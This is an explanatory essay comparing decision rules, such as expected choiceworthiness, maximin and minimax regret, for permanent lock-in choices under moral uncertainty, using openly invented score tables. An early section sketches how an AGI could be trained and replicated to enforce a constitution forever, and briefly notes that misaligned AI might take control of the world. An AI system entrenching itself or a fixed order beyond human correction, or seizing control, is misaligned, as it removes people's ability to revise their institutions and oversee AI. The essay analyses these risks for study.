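# Robust decision criteria for choosing permanent commitments across rival moral theories

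## What could be fixed forever, and how the options are scored

A decision criterion is a rule for picking one option from a list. Under the most familiar one, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds these up, and takes the option with the highest total. That works badly when nobody has reliable probabilities, and economists, philosophers and planners have designed several criteria for such cases. Under minimax regret, the chooser finds the furthest each option could fall short of the best alternative, and takes the option for which that shortfall is smallest. Under robust satisficing, the chooser sets a standard of "good enough" and prefers the option that meets it across the widest range of circumstances. Rules for imprecise probabilities use a set of probability assignments instead of one. In robust decision making, a planning method,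 analysts use computers to test policies against many possible futures, then revise the policies that fail.

Planners apply methods like these to climate adaptation and large infrastructure. A civilisation with advanced AI may also need such methods for a much bigger decision, because it may become able to fix some of its values or institutions permanently while people still do not know which moral theory is right. A permanent commitment is a value, rule or institution fixed so that later people cannot in practice undo it. Lock-in is the state in which such a commitment holds indefinitely, whether or not anyone chose it.

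The criteria come from published research, but no published study seems to apply all of them to this decision. Comparing them therefore requires an invented example, with four options and a table of made-up scores.

### How a commitment could become permanent

Past attempts to control the distant future failed because founders and rulers die, cannot determine what the next generation will value, and leave behind institutions that drift. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove all of these limits. The essay takes its central mechanism from an earlier report, *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

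Suppose one power (a country, an alliance or a world government) dominates all others and wants to preserve some constitution forever. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means. Either the AGI runs the country outright, or every military and police machine obeys the constitution, watches for attempts to build machines that don't, and defers to the constitutional AGI in disputes.
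3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check the working ones, because systems that keep learning may drift from their first goals.

The essay compares the last step to conjuring up Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. I think of the old kind of constitution as a text that remains after the people who interpret it have died.

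Storing an AGI would preserve the interpreter along with the text, and ordinary digital error correction can keep the file unchanged as long as somebody maintains the hardware.

None of this requires a world government. One country could do the same inside its borders, and the result would last if that country later came to dominate or kept a stable share of power. Two rivals could bind each other by treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs obey it. Verifying this would take much better tools for working out an AI's goals from its weights.

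The argument that lock-in is feasible depends on people being able to give an AGI a goal that it will keep. Current methods for doing so are imperfect. If they stay imperfect while AI grows more powerful, misaligned AI systems will probably control the world instead, which would be a form of lock-in that no human chose.

Enforcement may not be necessary. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and whoever designs them will choose their preferences. Forethought expects the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI to endorse the regime sincerely, because their designers would have made them that way. Moral views have changed partly because new people grow up and disagree with their elders. That could stop even without a dictator, if developers and parents all pass on the moral norms of their day. Very long lives would have a similar effect. The essay's example is Stalin uploading his mind in the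 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Control of space could also become permanent. International relations scholars call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than taking it. If that is true of star systems, whoever gets them first can keep them, so the initial allocation matters enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour whichever groups are strongest at that moment, and an auction would favour the richest. An allocation based on a principle might use a bad one. By the essay's estimate, sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours. A civilisation would first have to capture energy on that scale.

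A group can also reach permanent control in stages. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. They could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders don't need a method for permanent control at the outset, so the point of no return could come well before one exists. The essay adds that even a world that at first commits only to minimal moral norms could slide into a more thorough lock-in this way.

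Almost nothing in history has lasted, which is the obvious objection to the idea that anything could be fixed forever. The essay replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably and still comes to rest, but this analogy shows only that past flux is compatible with later stability. Its stronger argument is that the sources of upheaval could run out, as inventors exhaust the supply of disruptive technologies and conquest stops being worthwhile. Several such changes would probably have to happen together. MacAskill does not claim to be confident that they will, but estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

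People would also have a motive to fix their values permanently, because anyone who cares about a set of values has reason to fear that rivals will one day replace them. Leaving the future open can therefore look reckless to every side. Forecasts of when the choice might arise differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert gave 2050 for a comparable milestone, assuming it comes this century. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts' recent forecasts had been too slow.

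### Not knowing which moral theory is right

A moral theory is an account of what makes actions right or outcomes good, general enough to rank options that nobody has faced. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes it from uncertainty about morally relevant facts. For example, whether a certain kind of digital mind can suffer is, at least in large part, a factual question, but a complete description of that mind would not settle the moral question of whether preventing its suffering matters more than creating happiness elsewhere.

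A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in its only rival thinks the first is somewhat more likely to be right. In much of the literature on moral uncertainty, credences are taken as given and the question is how to act on them.

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the question, holding that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever anyone believes about them. Weatherson objects that a person who adjusts to moral uncertainty cares about rightness as such, when they should care about the things that make acts right. Harman worries that if moral beliefs could change what someone ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing. Their opponents reply that people have to decide without being able to look up the true principles. This doesn't refute the objectors, but a civilisation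 that agreed with them would still need a procedure for choosing and would still contain people who disagree about the true principles.

There is little to constrain credences in this setting. The standard term is deep uncertainty, which *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. A permanent moral commitment meets all three conditions. Nobody has a tested model of how moral opinion develops over thousands of years after AGI. Forecasters usually improve their probability estimates by comparing predictions with results, but there are no past results for this choice. The moral theories also disagree about how to value the outcomes.

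The right moral theory may not be on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows Robert Nozick's example of neolithic people trying to anticipate their effects on the twenty-first century, who arguably could not have thought of the key questions. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the lock-in essay, MacAskill (2025) recommends acting as if we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and calls committing today to one particular vision a great mistake. This counts heavily against commitments that fix a great deal, but much less against those that fix very little.

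RAND's phrase also covers two different situations, not knowing and not agreeing. The same numbers describe a council that gives each of three moral theories a credence of one third and a population split into three equal camps, each certain of its own theory. For the council, one third is a degree of belief, so choosing an option that does terribly under one theory risks a terrible mistake. In the population, a third of the people hold that theory, and the same option defeats them, though they can object, bargain or fight. Arguments may change the council's credences but won't persuade the camps, which can still trade with each other.

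Dividing the world equally is a natural settlement between the camps, but an odd policy for the council. If at most one of the three theories is right, the council would knowingly give at least two thirds of everything to theories that are wrong. Disagreement can also disappear while uncertainty remains, since people designed to share the same moral convictions could all be completely mistaken.

### The options and their scores

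The example uses three moral views in place of the many that people actually hold. Under total welfare, the sum of wellbeing is what counts. Under suffering-first, preventing severe suffering has priority. Under self-government, people must be able to rule themselves, even if some other arrangement would make them happier. The civilisation has four options:

- Welfare order: fix the welfare-maximising order everywhere.
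- Division: split all resources permanently into equal shares for the three views.
- Short list: fix a few prohibitions and leave the rest revisable.
- No commitment: fix nothing.

The results of the less binding options depend on how later people use their freedom, so the example considers two cases. Later deliberation goes well if society reaches something like what MacAskill calls viatopia, where it can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, many moral views flourish, and major decisions are made thoughtfully. It goes badly if, for example, a small group takes power and no longer has to answer objections. Forethought expects such a group to do worse than random people would, because those who seek absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. The example assigns no probability to either case.

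Combining the three views with the two ways deliberation could go gives six cases. Each cell shows two scores from 0 (terrible) to 100 (ideal), the first if deliberation goes well and the second if it goes badly.

| Option | Total welfare | Suffering-first | Self-government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 90 / 90 | 30 / 30 | 20 / 20 |
| Division | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Short list | 80 / 50 | 80 / 40 | 85 / 40 |
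| No commitment | 90 / 20 | 85 / 5 | 95 / 15 |

Every number here is invented. The table illustrates how the criteria differ and is not evidence about how any real future would go.

Welfare order has the same score in both halves of each cell because later deliberation can no longer change anything. It scores 90 rather than 100 under total welfare because today's designers may have misunderstood what wellbeing is. It scores only 30 under suffering-first because total welfare can be very high despite a lot of severe suffering, if happiness elsewhere outweighs it. It scores 20 under self-government because its inhabitants, however happy, cannot change the order they live in.

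Division is just as permanent and scores 50 under every view. That score would follow if, under each view, its own third of the resources earned full marks, adding about 33 points, and the other two thirds earned a quarter of full marks, adding about 17.

Under Short list, the outcome depends on later people, but within limits set by the prohibitions. If they deliberate well, Short list scores 5 to 10 points lower than No commitment, depending on the view, because a rule written now may forbid things that wiser people would want. It scores 25 to 35 points higher if they deliberate badly. This advantage assumes that the prohibitions hold even when everything else goes wrong. If that is doubtful, the second number in each cell of the row should be lower, which weakens the case for Short list.

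Making no permanent commitment has the widest range of scores. It scores 95 under the self-government theory if things go well, because later people are bound only by their own decisions. It scores 5 under the suffering-first theory if things go badly, because whoever ends up in charge could cause suffering on a vast scale and no rule would prevent it.

In any pair of options, each is better than the other in at least one of the six cases. Short list is never the best or the worst. The table alone therefore does not settle the choice, and the chooser needs a criterion.

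Putting all three views on one scale from 0 to 100 is also a large assumption, because it treats ten points lost under suffering-first as equal to ten points lost under self-government. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense at all, and some moral theories only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

### How much each option leaves open

The scores measure how good the results are, but a separate measure is needed for how much choice remains for later people. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed one in 1972 for planners who must take a first decision now and others later. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines it as the share of acceptable options at the planning horizon that are compatible with the initial commitment. This is n(Sᵢ)/n(S), where S is the set of all acceptable end states, Sᵢ is the subset still reachable after decision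 i, and n counts the members of a set. Rosenhead calls this measure robustness, but "openness index" is less confusing here because "robust" in robust satisficing and robust decision making refers to performing acceptably across many cases.

Suppose 20 long-run arrangements are acceptable, meaning that each is good enough under at least one of the three views.

| Option | Acceptable end states still reachable | Openness index |
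| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Division | 5 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Short list | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| No commitment | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

These counts, like the scores, are invented. Welfare order leaves no arrangement open except itself. Division leaves a few variants open, since each view's adherents can still arrange their own share in different ways. The prohibitions in Short list happen to exclude four acceptable arrangements.

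The index depends on how an analyst counts arrangements and how strict the test of acceptability is. If an analyst split each of those four excluded arrangements into two variants, Short list would leave 16 of 24 and its index would drop to 0.67, although nothing in the world had changed. If an arrangement had to be good enough under all three views, Welfare order would probably fall to zero. The index also gives a barely acceptable arrangement the same weight as a superb one. A 1973 comment in *Viewpoints*, the correspondence pages of *Operational Research Quarterly*, described the measure as a supplementary criterion for choosing an initial decision, and it is sensible to use it that way, alongside the scores.

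The index also measures openness only at the moment of choice. The No commitment option scores 1.00 because the civilisation has closed nothing off, but someone else may later fix everything, perhaps by the ten-, twenty- and forty-year steps described above. If that person imposed a single acceptable order, the index would fall to 0.05. Suppose this happens with probability q under No commitment, and suppose, generously, that the prohibitions on the Short list would reliably prevent it. Later people then inherit an average openness of 1 − 0.95q under No commitment and 0.80 under Short list, so Short list leaves more open on average once q exceeds about 0.21.

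## Maximising expected value across moral theories

The standard rule for acting under moral uncertainty treats rival moral theories the way ordinary expected-value reasoning treats possible outcomes. The chooser takes an option's score under each theory, multiplies it by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers call the score an option's choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it if the theory is right. The rule's full name is therefore maximising expected choiceworthiness. The total for an option a is

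EC(a) = c₁v₁(a) + c₂v₂(a) + … + cₙvₙ(a)

where cᵢ is the chooser's credence in theory i, vᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a under that theory, and the credences add up to 1. Minimax regret and the other robust criteria are attempts to replace this rule or supplement it.

### What the rule recommends in the example

If later deliberation has probability p of going well, Short list is worth 80p + 50(1 − p) under total welfare, and so on for the other cells. With a credence of one third in each view, the invented scores give these totals:

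| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Division | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short list | 43.3 + 38.3p | 47.2 | 62.5 | 77.8 |
| No commitment | 13.3 + 76.7p | 21.0 | 51.7 | 82.3 |

Division has the highest expected value if p is below about 0.17, Short list if p is between about 0.17 and 0.78, and No commitment if p is higher. Welfare order is never the best option, because it always scores 3.3 points lower than Division. A council with evenly split credences would therefore divide everything permanently only if it thought good deliberation was very unlikely.

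Credences matter as much as p. Suppose p is 0.5 and the other two views share the remaining credence equally. Welfare order then wins once credence in total welfare passes 0.59. At 0.60 it beats Short list by 64 points to 63.5. Choosing it for that half-point lead lowers the openness index from 0.80 to 0.05, although the council thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is locking in a world that deserves a score of 30 or 20. The rule has no safety margin for irreversible choices beyond what the scores already reflect. The 0.59 threshold also rises with p, from about 0.38 if deliberation is certain to go badly to 0.89 if p is 0.9.

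### The case for the rule

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend the rule for cases where theories quantify how much better one option is than another and those amounts are comparable across theories. Part of their argument is that the main rivals fail.

Under a rival approach, My Favourite Theory, people follow whichever theory they find most credible. But the result depends on how they count theories. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.4 in total welfare and 0.3 in each of the others, so it picks Welfare order. It then learns that "total welfare" covers two theories, one about pleasure and one about satisfied desires, and gives each 0.2. Its favourites are now suffering-first and self-government, which both rank Short list higher when p is 0.5, so the council switches to Short list even though the options haven't changed.

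Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, reply that two theories count as one only if the chooser is certain that they will never recommend different things. MacAskill and Ord answer that this distinguishes so many theories that nobody has much credence in any of them. They imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to people who are worse off matter more. Under My Favourite Theory, she would have to follow utilitarianism even when she is 98 per cent sure that it is wrong.

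Another rival is My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whichever option is most likely to be right. It avoids the counting problem but doesn't account for how much is at stake. In one of the paper's examples, Susan, a doctor, has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the human 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100. If Susan splits it, each gets 49. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. My Favourite Option rules out splitting the vial because that is slightly wrong on either view, even though it seems to be the only choice that isn't reckless.

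Short list is in the same position as the split vial. It is not the best option in any of the example's six cases, while No commitment is best or joint best in three. If the cases are equally likely, My Favourite Option recommends No commitment, even though Short list's expected score is almost 11 points higher.

The positive argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. A moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but people can still assign it a probability, as they can with a claim about the thousandth digit of pi. Someone who hasn't calculated that digit can sensibly pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7. People may also be unable to tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who wonders whether chickens are persons may not know whether she is missing a fact about chickens or a moral truth about persons, and it would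 be odd if her decision about whether to eat chicken depended on which it was.

This argument supports less than the paper's title suggests. MacAskill and Ord say they would accept a risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if one turned out to be correct for factual uncertainty. By the same reasoning, if planners are right to abandon expected value when they lack trustworthy probabilities, a council that lacks trustworthy credences should abandon it too.

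### Whether moral theories share a unit

The rule adds up scores from different theories, which makes sense only if the scores are in the same unit. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares adding them without a common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. If one theory values only happiness and another only virtue, neither provides a way to convert between the two.

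In the example, everything can turn on the exchange rate. Suppose one point under total welfare is worth three points under either of the other views. With equal credences and p at 0.5, Welfare order now beats Short list by 106.7 to 105.8. The council has not changed its mind about which theory is right or about what the future will be like. (Changing the unit can also reverse the verdict of minimax regret.)

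Some comparisons seem easy. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everybody's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about the value of everyone else's wellbeing, so the two theories share a unit. The philosopher Jacob Ross generalises the idea by using something that two theories don't dispute to set the scale between them.

This works less well for the three views in the example. If total welfare and suffering-first assign the same value to happiness, suffering-first gives more weight to suffering and has the higher stakes. If they assign the same value to suffering instead, suffering-first gives less weight to happiness and has the lower stakes. Self-government may have no undisputed point in common with either.

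MacAskill has suggested that choiceworthiness has an absolute scale, as electric charge does. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, objects that even if such a scale exists, its existence doesn't show which numbers to put in the table.

Normalisation avoids the search for a natural unit. The chooser rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread, then applies the rule. For theories whose scores measure how much better one option is than another but share no unit, *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) favours giving each theory's scores a variance of 1 across the options. Tripling the scores under total welfare then makes no difference, because the rescaling cancels it out. With p at 0.5, Short list wins at equal credences, and Welfare order needs a credence in total welfare of 0.62 rather than 0.59 to win.

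For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda count from voting theory, in which the worst option gets 1 point, the next worst 2, and so on. This raises the threshold to 0.75. A council with credence 0.7 in total welfare should therefore fix the welfare-maximising order permanently under one reasonable way of handling the missing unit, but not under the other.

Van de Poel found a similar spread of results when applying several rules to a hypothetical COVID-19 lockdown decision. A full lockdown ranked highest under expected choiceworthiness, a partial one under the Borda version, and no lockdown under maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case.

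Normalisation gives theories with equal credence an equal say, and its critics object to this. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding ethics of giving to the global poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. This person's choices matter far more if Singer is right than if Dudeism is, and normalisation hides that difference. Another, more practical weakness is that the spread depends on which options are on the list, so whoever draws up the list influences the exchange rate.

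Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that choosers leave out moral theories and assign credences directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy the options are. A reply, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, accepts that people could use this method but argues that they would still have to justify their value comparisons. That seems right, since a council unsure whether Welfare order deserves 90 or 20 still needs a reason for putting both numbers on one scale.

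A theory might also assign each option a range of scores instead of a precise one. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* shows that the result can then depend on which number in one theory's range the chooser pairs with which number in another's. Nothing in either theory determines which pairing is correct. In the paper's example, one pairing permits either of two options, while another permits only the first.

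### Theories with enormous stakes

If theories do share a unit, a theory with very low credence can still control the decision if the stakes are huge under that theory. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.01 in total welfare and splits the rest equally. With p at 0.5, Welfare order wins once a point under total welfare is worth about 144 points under the other views. Some versions of total welfare could easily reach that ratio, since they set no limit on how much better a world becomes as happy beings are added, and a civilisation that settles other galaxies could add a great many. The example hides this problem by scoring every view from 0 to 100.

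*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any set of theories and options, adding theories with an arbitrarily small total credence can determine the whole ranking of options under the rule of maximising expected value. It proves the same of maximin, which ignores credences.

Infinite stakes pose a worse problem. One theory might hold that binding future people without their consent is infinitely wrong, and another that leaving them free to cause extreme suffering is infinitely wrong. If someone has any credence in both, and in theories that make the same choices infinitely right, no option has a defined expected value. MacAskill and Ord admit that this "simply breaks" the rule. Their main reply is that tiny chances of infinite value cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory, so a solution there should also work here.

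Baker doubts that any of the available solutions can be carried over:

- Some decision theorists put a ceiling on how much anything can matter. But a person who is morally uncertain can't insist that every theory has such a ceiling, because total welfare, for one, does not.
- A risk-averse chooser could give small credences less weight than their size suggests. Unless that weight falls to zero, a large enough stake still wins. If it does fall to zero, the chooser will accept a tiny chance of doom in return for a near-certain penny.
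- The chooser could convert each theory's scores into a utility that levels off. This prevents fanaticism but also hides real differences. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.49, says that 100,000 units are at stake, and another, with credence 0.51, says 10,000. With a limit of 100, both stakes come out at about 100 and the second theory wins, which seems wrong. The chooser should also be unsure whether this much risk aversion is appropriate.
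- The chooser could leave out theories known to be false. People may know that a mugger who promises them astronomical rewards is lying, but they don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Any theory has an amplified twin that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons and multiplies the stakes, and argument can hardly tell the two apart.

Normalisation would work, but it would treat Singer and Dudeism alike. Szabo and colleagues suggest two other repairs. One discards the most extreme scores for each option before averaging. The other, the highest median, ranks options by their credence-weighted median score, and they proved that it is completely free of fanaticism. In the example, with p at 0.5 and equal credences, it picks Short list. Once credence in total welfare passes 0.5, however, it ignores the other two views and picks Welfare order, sooner than the original rule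 does. The method protects the majority from a fanatical minority but gives the minority no protection, which is a serious defect when the choice is permanent.

### Where the credences come from

The rule also requires numerical credences, and it isn't obvious that anything determines them. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts assigning intermediate probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about treating moral and factual uncertainty alike.

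Some computer scientists use the share of people who hold each theory as its weight, although that measures disagreement, not uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, start from these shares and adjust them to the situation. They argue, for example, that a theory that judges actions by their consequences should get less weight when an agent can't predict those consequences well. The weights can therefore differ between actions, because some actions have less predictable consequences than others.

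They then prove that this can violate unanimity. Suppose, for example, that a firefighting robot can enter the room on its left or the one on its right. The left room scores 1 and the right 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under another, so the left room is better under both. The weights on the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when the robot evaluates the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 when it evaluates the right. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

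The same thing can happen in the example table. If p is 0.9, every view prefers No commitment to Short list. Suppose the council gives suffering-first a weight of 0.8 when it judges No commitment, because it thinks suffering is the main danger there, and gives self-government a weight of 0.8 when it judges Short list. In both cases, each of the other views gets 0.1. Short list then wins by 79.7 to 78.6.

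Szabo and Modgil regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. It surely is a fault when the commitment is permanent, since the council would be overruling every moral view it finds credible. The council would do better to put doubts about prediction into p or the scores and use the same credences for every option.

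Van de Poel objects more broadly that credences assume exactly one theory is right, when several may each identify reasons that matter. Uncertainty can also create moral reasons, such as a reason to prefer decisions that people can adjust later. A government that imposed a lockdown because of an expected-value calculation could explain the arithmetic to its citizens but not the moral reasons behind the decision. A defender can answer that elections also justify decisions by procedure, but Van de Poel replies that elections have a democratic legitimacy that the calculation lacks. This reply is even stronger against a permanent commitment, because most of the people it binds will never have had a vote.

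The choice of option can depend on the exact credences, although MacAskill and Ord say that nothing in their arguments does. They also say that a version of their view could use imprecise credences. Suppose a council can say only that its credence in total welfare is between 0.5 and 0.7. With p at 0.5, Short list wins at one end of that range and Welfare order wins at the other. Rules for credal sets deal with this situation. MacAskill and colleagues say that the right rule depends on how much information the chooser has. By analogy with factual uncertainty, they suggest that someone with definite credences might do best to maximise expected value, while someone with no idea what credences to assign might do best to use maximin.

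## Minimax regret and maximin

Two old rules compare options by how badly each might turn out, so a council can use them even if it has no idea what credences or probabilities to assign. Under maximin, the council picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Under minimax regret, it picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best alternative is smallest.

The statistician Abraham Wald made the worst case central to his theory of statistical decisions, which he published as a book in 1950. Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed minimising regret instead. The economist Charles Manski has since built much of the case for using regret in public policy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines both rules in one notation. Let w(c, s) be the score of option c in case s. The regret of c in that case is

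R(c, s) = (the highest w(d, s) for any available option d) − w(c, s)

Under maximin, the chooser picks the c with the highest minimum of w(c, s) across all cases. Under minimax regret, the chooser picks the c with the lowest maximum of R(c, s).

### The two rules on the example table

An option's regret in each case is the best score that any option achieves in that case minus the option's own score. Under total welfare, the best score is 90 whether later deliberation goes well or badly. Under suffering-first, it is 85 if deliberation goes well and 50 if it goes badly. Under self-government, it is 95 if deliberation goes well and 50 if it goes badly. For example, if self-government is right and deliberation goes well, No commitment scores 95 and Welfare order scores 20, so the regret of choosing Welfare order is 75.

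The middle columns below show regrets, with the good case first. Like the scores behind them, they are invented.

| Option | Total welfare | Suffering-first | Self-government | Lowest score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 0 / 0 | 55 / 20 | 75 / 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Division | 40 / 40 | 35 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Short list | 10 / 40 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 40 | 40 |
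| No commitment | 0 / 70 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 35 | 5 | 70 |

The council picks Division under maximin and Short list under minimax regret. Division's openness index is 0.25 and Short list's is 0.80, so later people would have good reason to care which rule the council used.

A council using maximin compares options only by their lowest scores. Short list scores 30 to 35 points more than Division if deliberation goes well, and at most 10 points less if it goes badly. But even if Short list scored 100 in all three good cases, its lowest score would still be 40, and the council would still choose Division.

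Regret measures what the council gave up by not knowing which case was true. Welfare order scores 20 under self-government whether deliberation goes well or badly, but its regret is 75 in the good case and 30 in the bad one, because the best alternatives score 95 and 50. A poor result counts heavily only if the council could have had a much better one. The drawback of minimax regret is a lower worst-case score, since Short list can end at 40 and Division can't.

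Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends minimax regret on the ground that a decision with small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal" across all cases. He adds that minimax regret and maximin are equivalent only in special circumstances, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every case. If the best achievable score were 100 in each of the six cases, every regret would be 100 minus the score, so each option's largest regret would occur where its score was lowest.

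Short list's largest regret is also only slightly smaller than Division's, at 40 against 45. It occurs if total welfare is right and deliberation goes badly, in which case Short list scores 50 and Welfare order would have scored 90. If the prohibitions held slightly less well and Short list's score there fell below 45, a council using minimax regret would switch to Division.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

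Suppose someone proposes a fifth option, a suffering-minimising order that permanently puts preventing severe suffering ahead of everything else. It scores 90 under suffering-first and 10 under each of the other two views, however deliberation goes.

| Option | Largest regret, four options | Largest regret, five options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare order | 75 | 75 |
| Division | 45 | 45 |
| Short list | 40 | 50 |
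| No commitment | 70 | 85 |
| Suffering-minimising order | not available | 85 |

The new option has a largest regret of 85, so the council would never choose it. But it raises the best available score under suffering-first to 90, even if deliberation goes badly. Short list scores 40 in that bad case, so its regret rises from 10, when the best alternative was Division at 50, to 50. The council therefore switches from Short list to Division.

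If the council compares only Short list and Division, their largest regrets are 10 and 35, so it chooses Short list. If it then drops Division and compares Short list with the other three options, it still chooses Short list. It chooses Division only if it considers all five options at once. The outcome can therefore depend on who sets the agenda, or on who adds a hopeless option to the list.

Minimax regret violates Property α, which Stewart (2024) states in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. The principle requires an option that is acceptable on a longer list to stay acceptable when other options are removed. Division is acceptable on the list of five, but not once the suffering-minimising order is removed. Maximin satisfies the principle because an option's lowest score doesn't depend on what else is available. John Milnor used a closely related condition in 1954 to distinguish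 such rules.

The simplest of several defences of this menu dependence is that the new option changes what the council can achieve. Before it existed, the council could get at most 50 if suffering-first was right and deliberation went badly. Now it could get 90 in that case, so choosing Short list means giving up 50 points, and a sensible council might well care about that.

Another defence of minimax regret answers theorists who start from appealing conditions on choice and prove which rules satisfy them. Manski holds that these theorems can be used to interpret choices but not to prescribe them. He thinks a decision maker should look at the substantive consequences of each option, and that regret reflects these by measuring how much a lack of knowledge harms the quality of the decision.

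The third defence comes from DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They consider a population whose members disagree about which case is true. For each group, a policy's regret is how far it falls short of what that group thinks best, so minimising the largest regret limits the worst shortfall for any group. Such complaints do depend on the alternatives. People who put suffering first have more to complain about if the council rejected an order that would have nearly ended suffering than if nobody could have built one. However, this defence supports the rule better for three camps who disagree than for one council that is unsure.

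All of these defences depend on the council knowing its options. Manski takes the list of options as given in his formal analysis, which is reasonable for a choice between two medical treatments, but nobody has a list of the permanent arrangements open to a civilisation with advanced AI. The council could try to solve this by including every feasible arrangement, among them an ideal order for each view. If each ideal order scores 100 under its own view whatever later people do, the best score is 100 in all six cases. Minimax regret then gives the same answer as maximin, and the council picks Division. Short list did well in the original table partly because the alternatives were so poor. If deliberation went badly, no option in the table scored more than 50 under suffering-first or self-government.

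### How much each view has at stake

Minimax regret also depends on the units used for each theory's scores. Doubling every score under total welfare doubles every regret under that theory. The largest regrets become 75 for Welfare order, 80 for Division, 80 for Short list and 140 for No commitment, so the council now fixes the welfare-maximising order everywhere, although all three views rank the options as they did before.

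Minimax regret switches to Welfare order once the total welfare scores are multiplied by more than 1.875. A council that maximised expected value with a 1 per cent credence in total welfare switched only once a point under that view was worth about 144 points under the others. Minimax regret does not use credences, so a factor of two is enough even if the council thinks total welfare is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can rule out a factor of that size, because there is no agreed unit for comparing moral theories.

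Maximin goes wrong in a different way. Division still wins when the total welfare scores are doubled, but subtracting 40 from each of them makes the lowest score 20 for Welfare order and 10 for both Division and Short list, so a council using maximin switches to Welfare order. Subtracting a constant doesn't change regret, because the best score falls by the same amount. In terms that Szabo and colleagues take from social choice theory, maximin relies on comparing levels across theories, and minimax regret on comparing the sizes of gains and losses.

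A theory can therefore dominate the decision under maximin only if it gives very low scores, but under minimax regret any theory can do so if its scores for the options differ widely. In a version of the firefighting robot's choice from Szabo and colleagues, one theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. If an optimistic theory scores them 1,000 and 2,000, a robot using maximin still goes left, because the first theory gives each room its lowest score. A robot using minimax regret would go right, since going left risks a regret of 1,000 and going right risks a regret of only 1.

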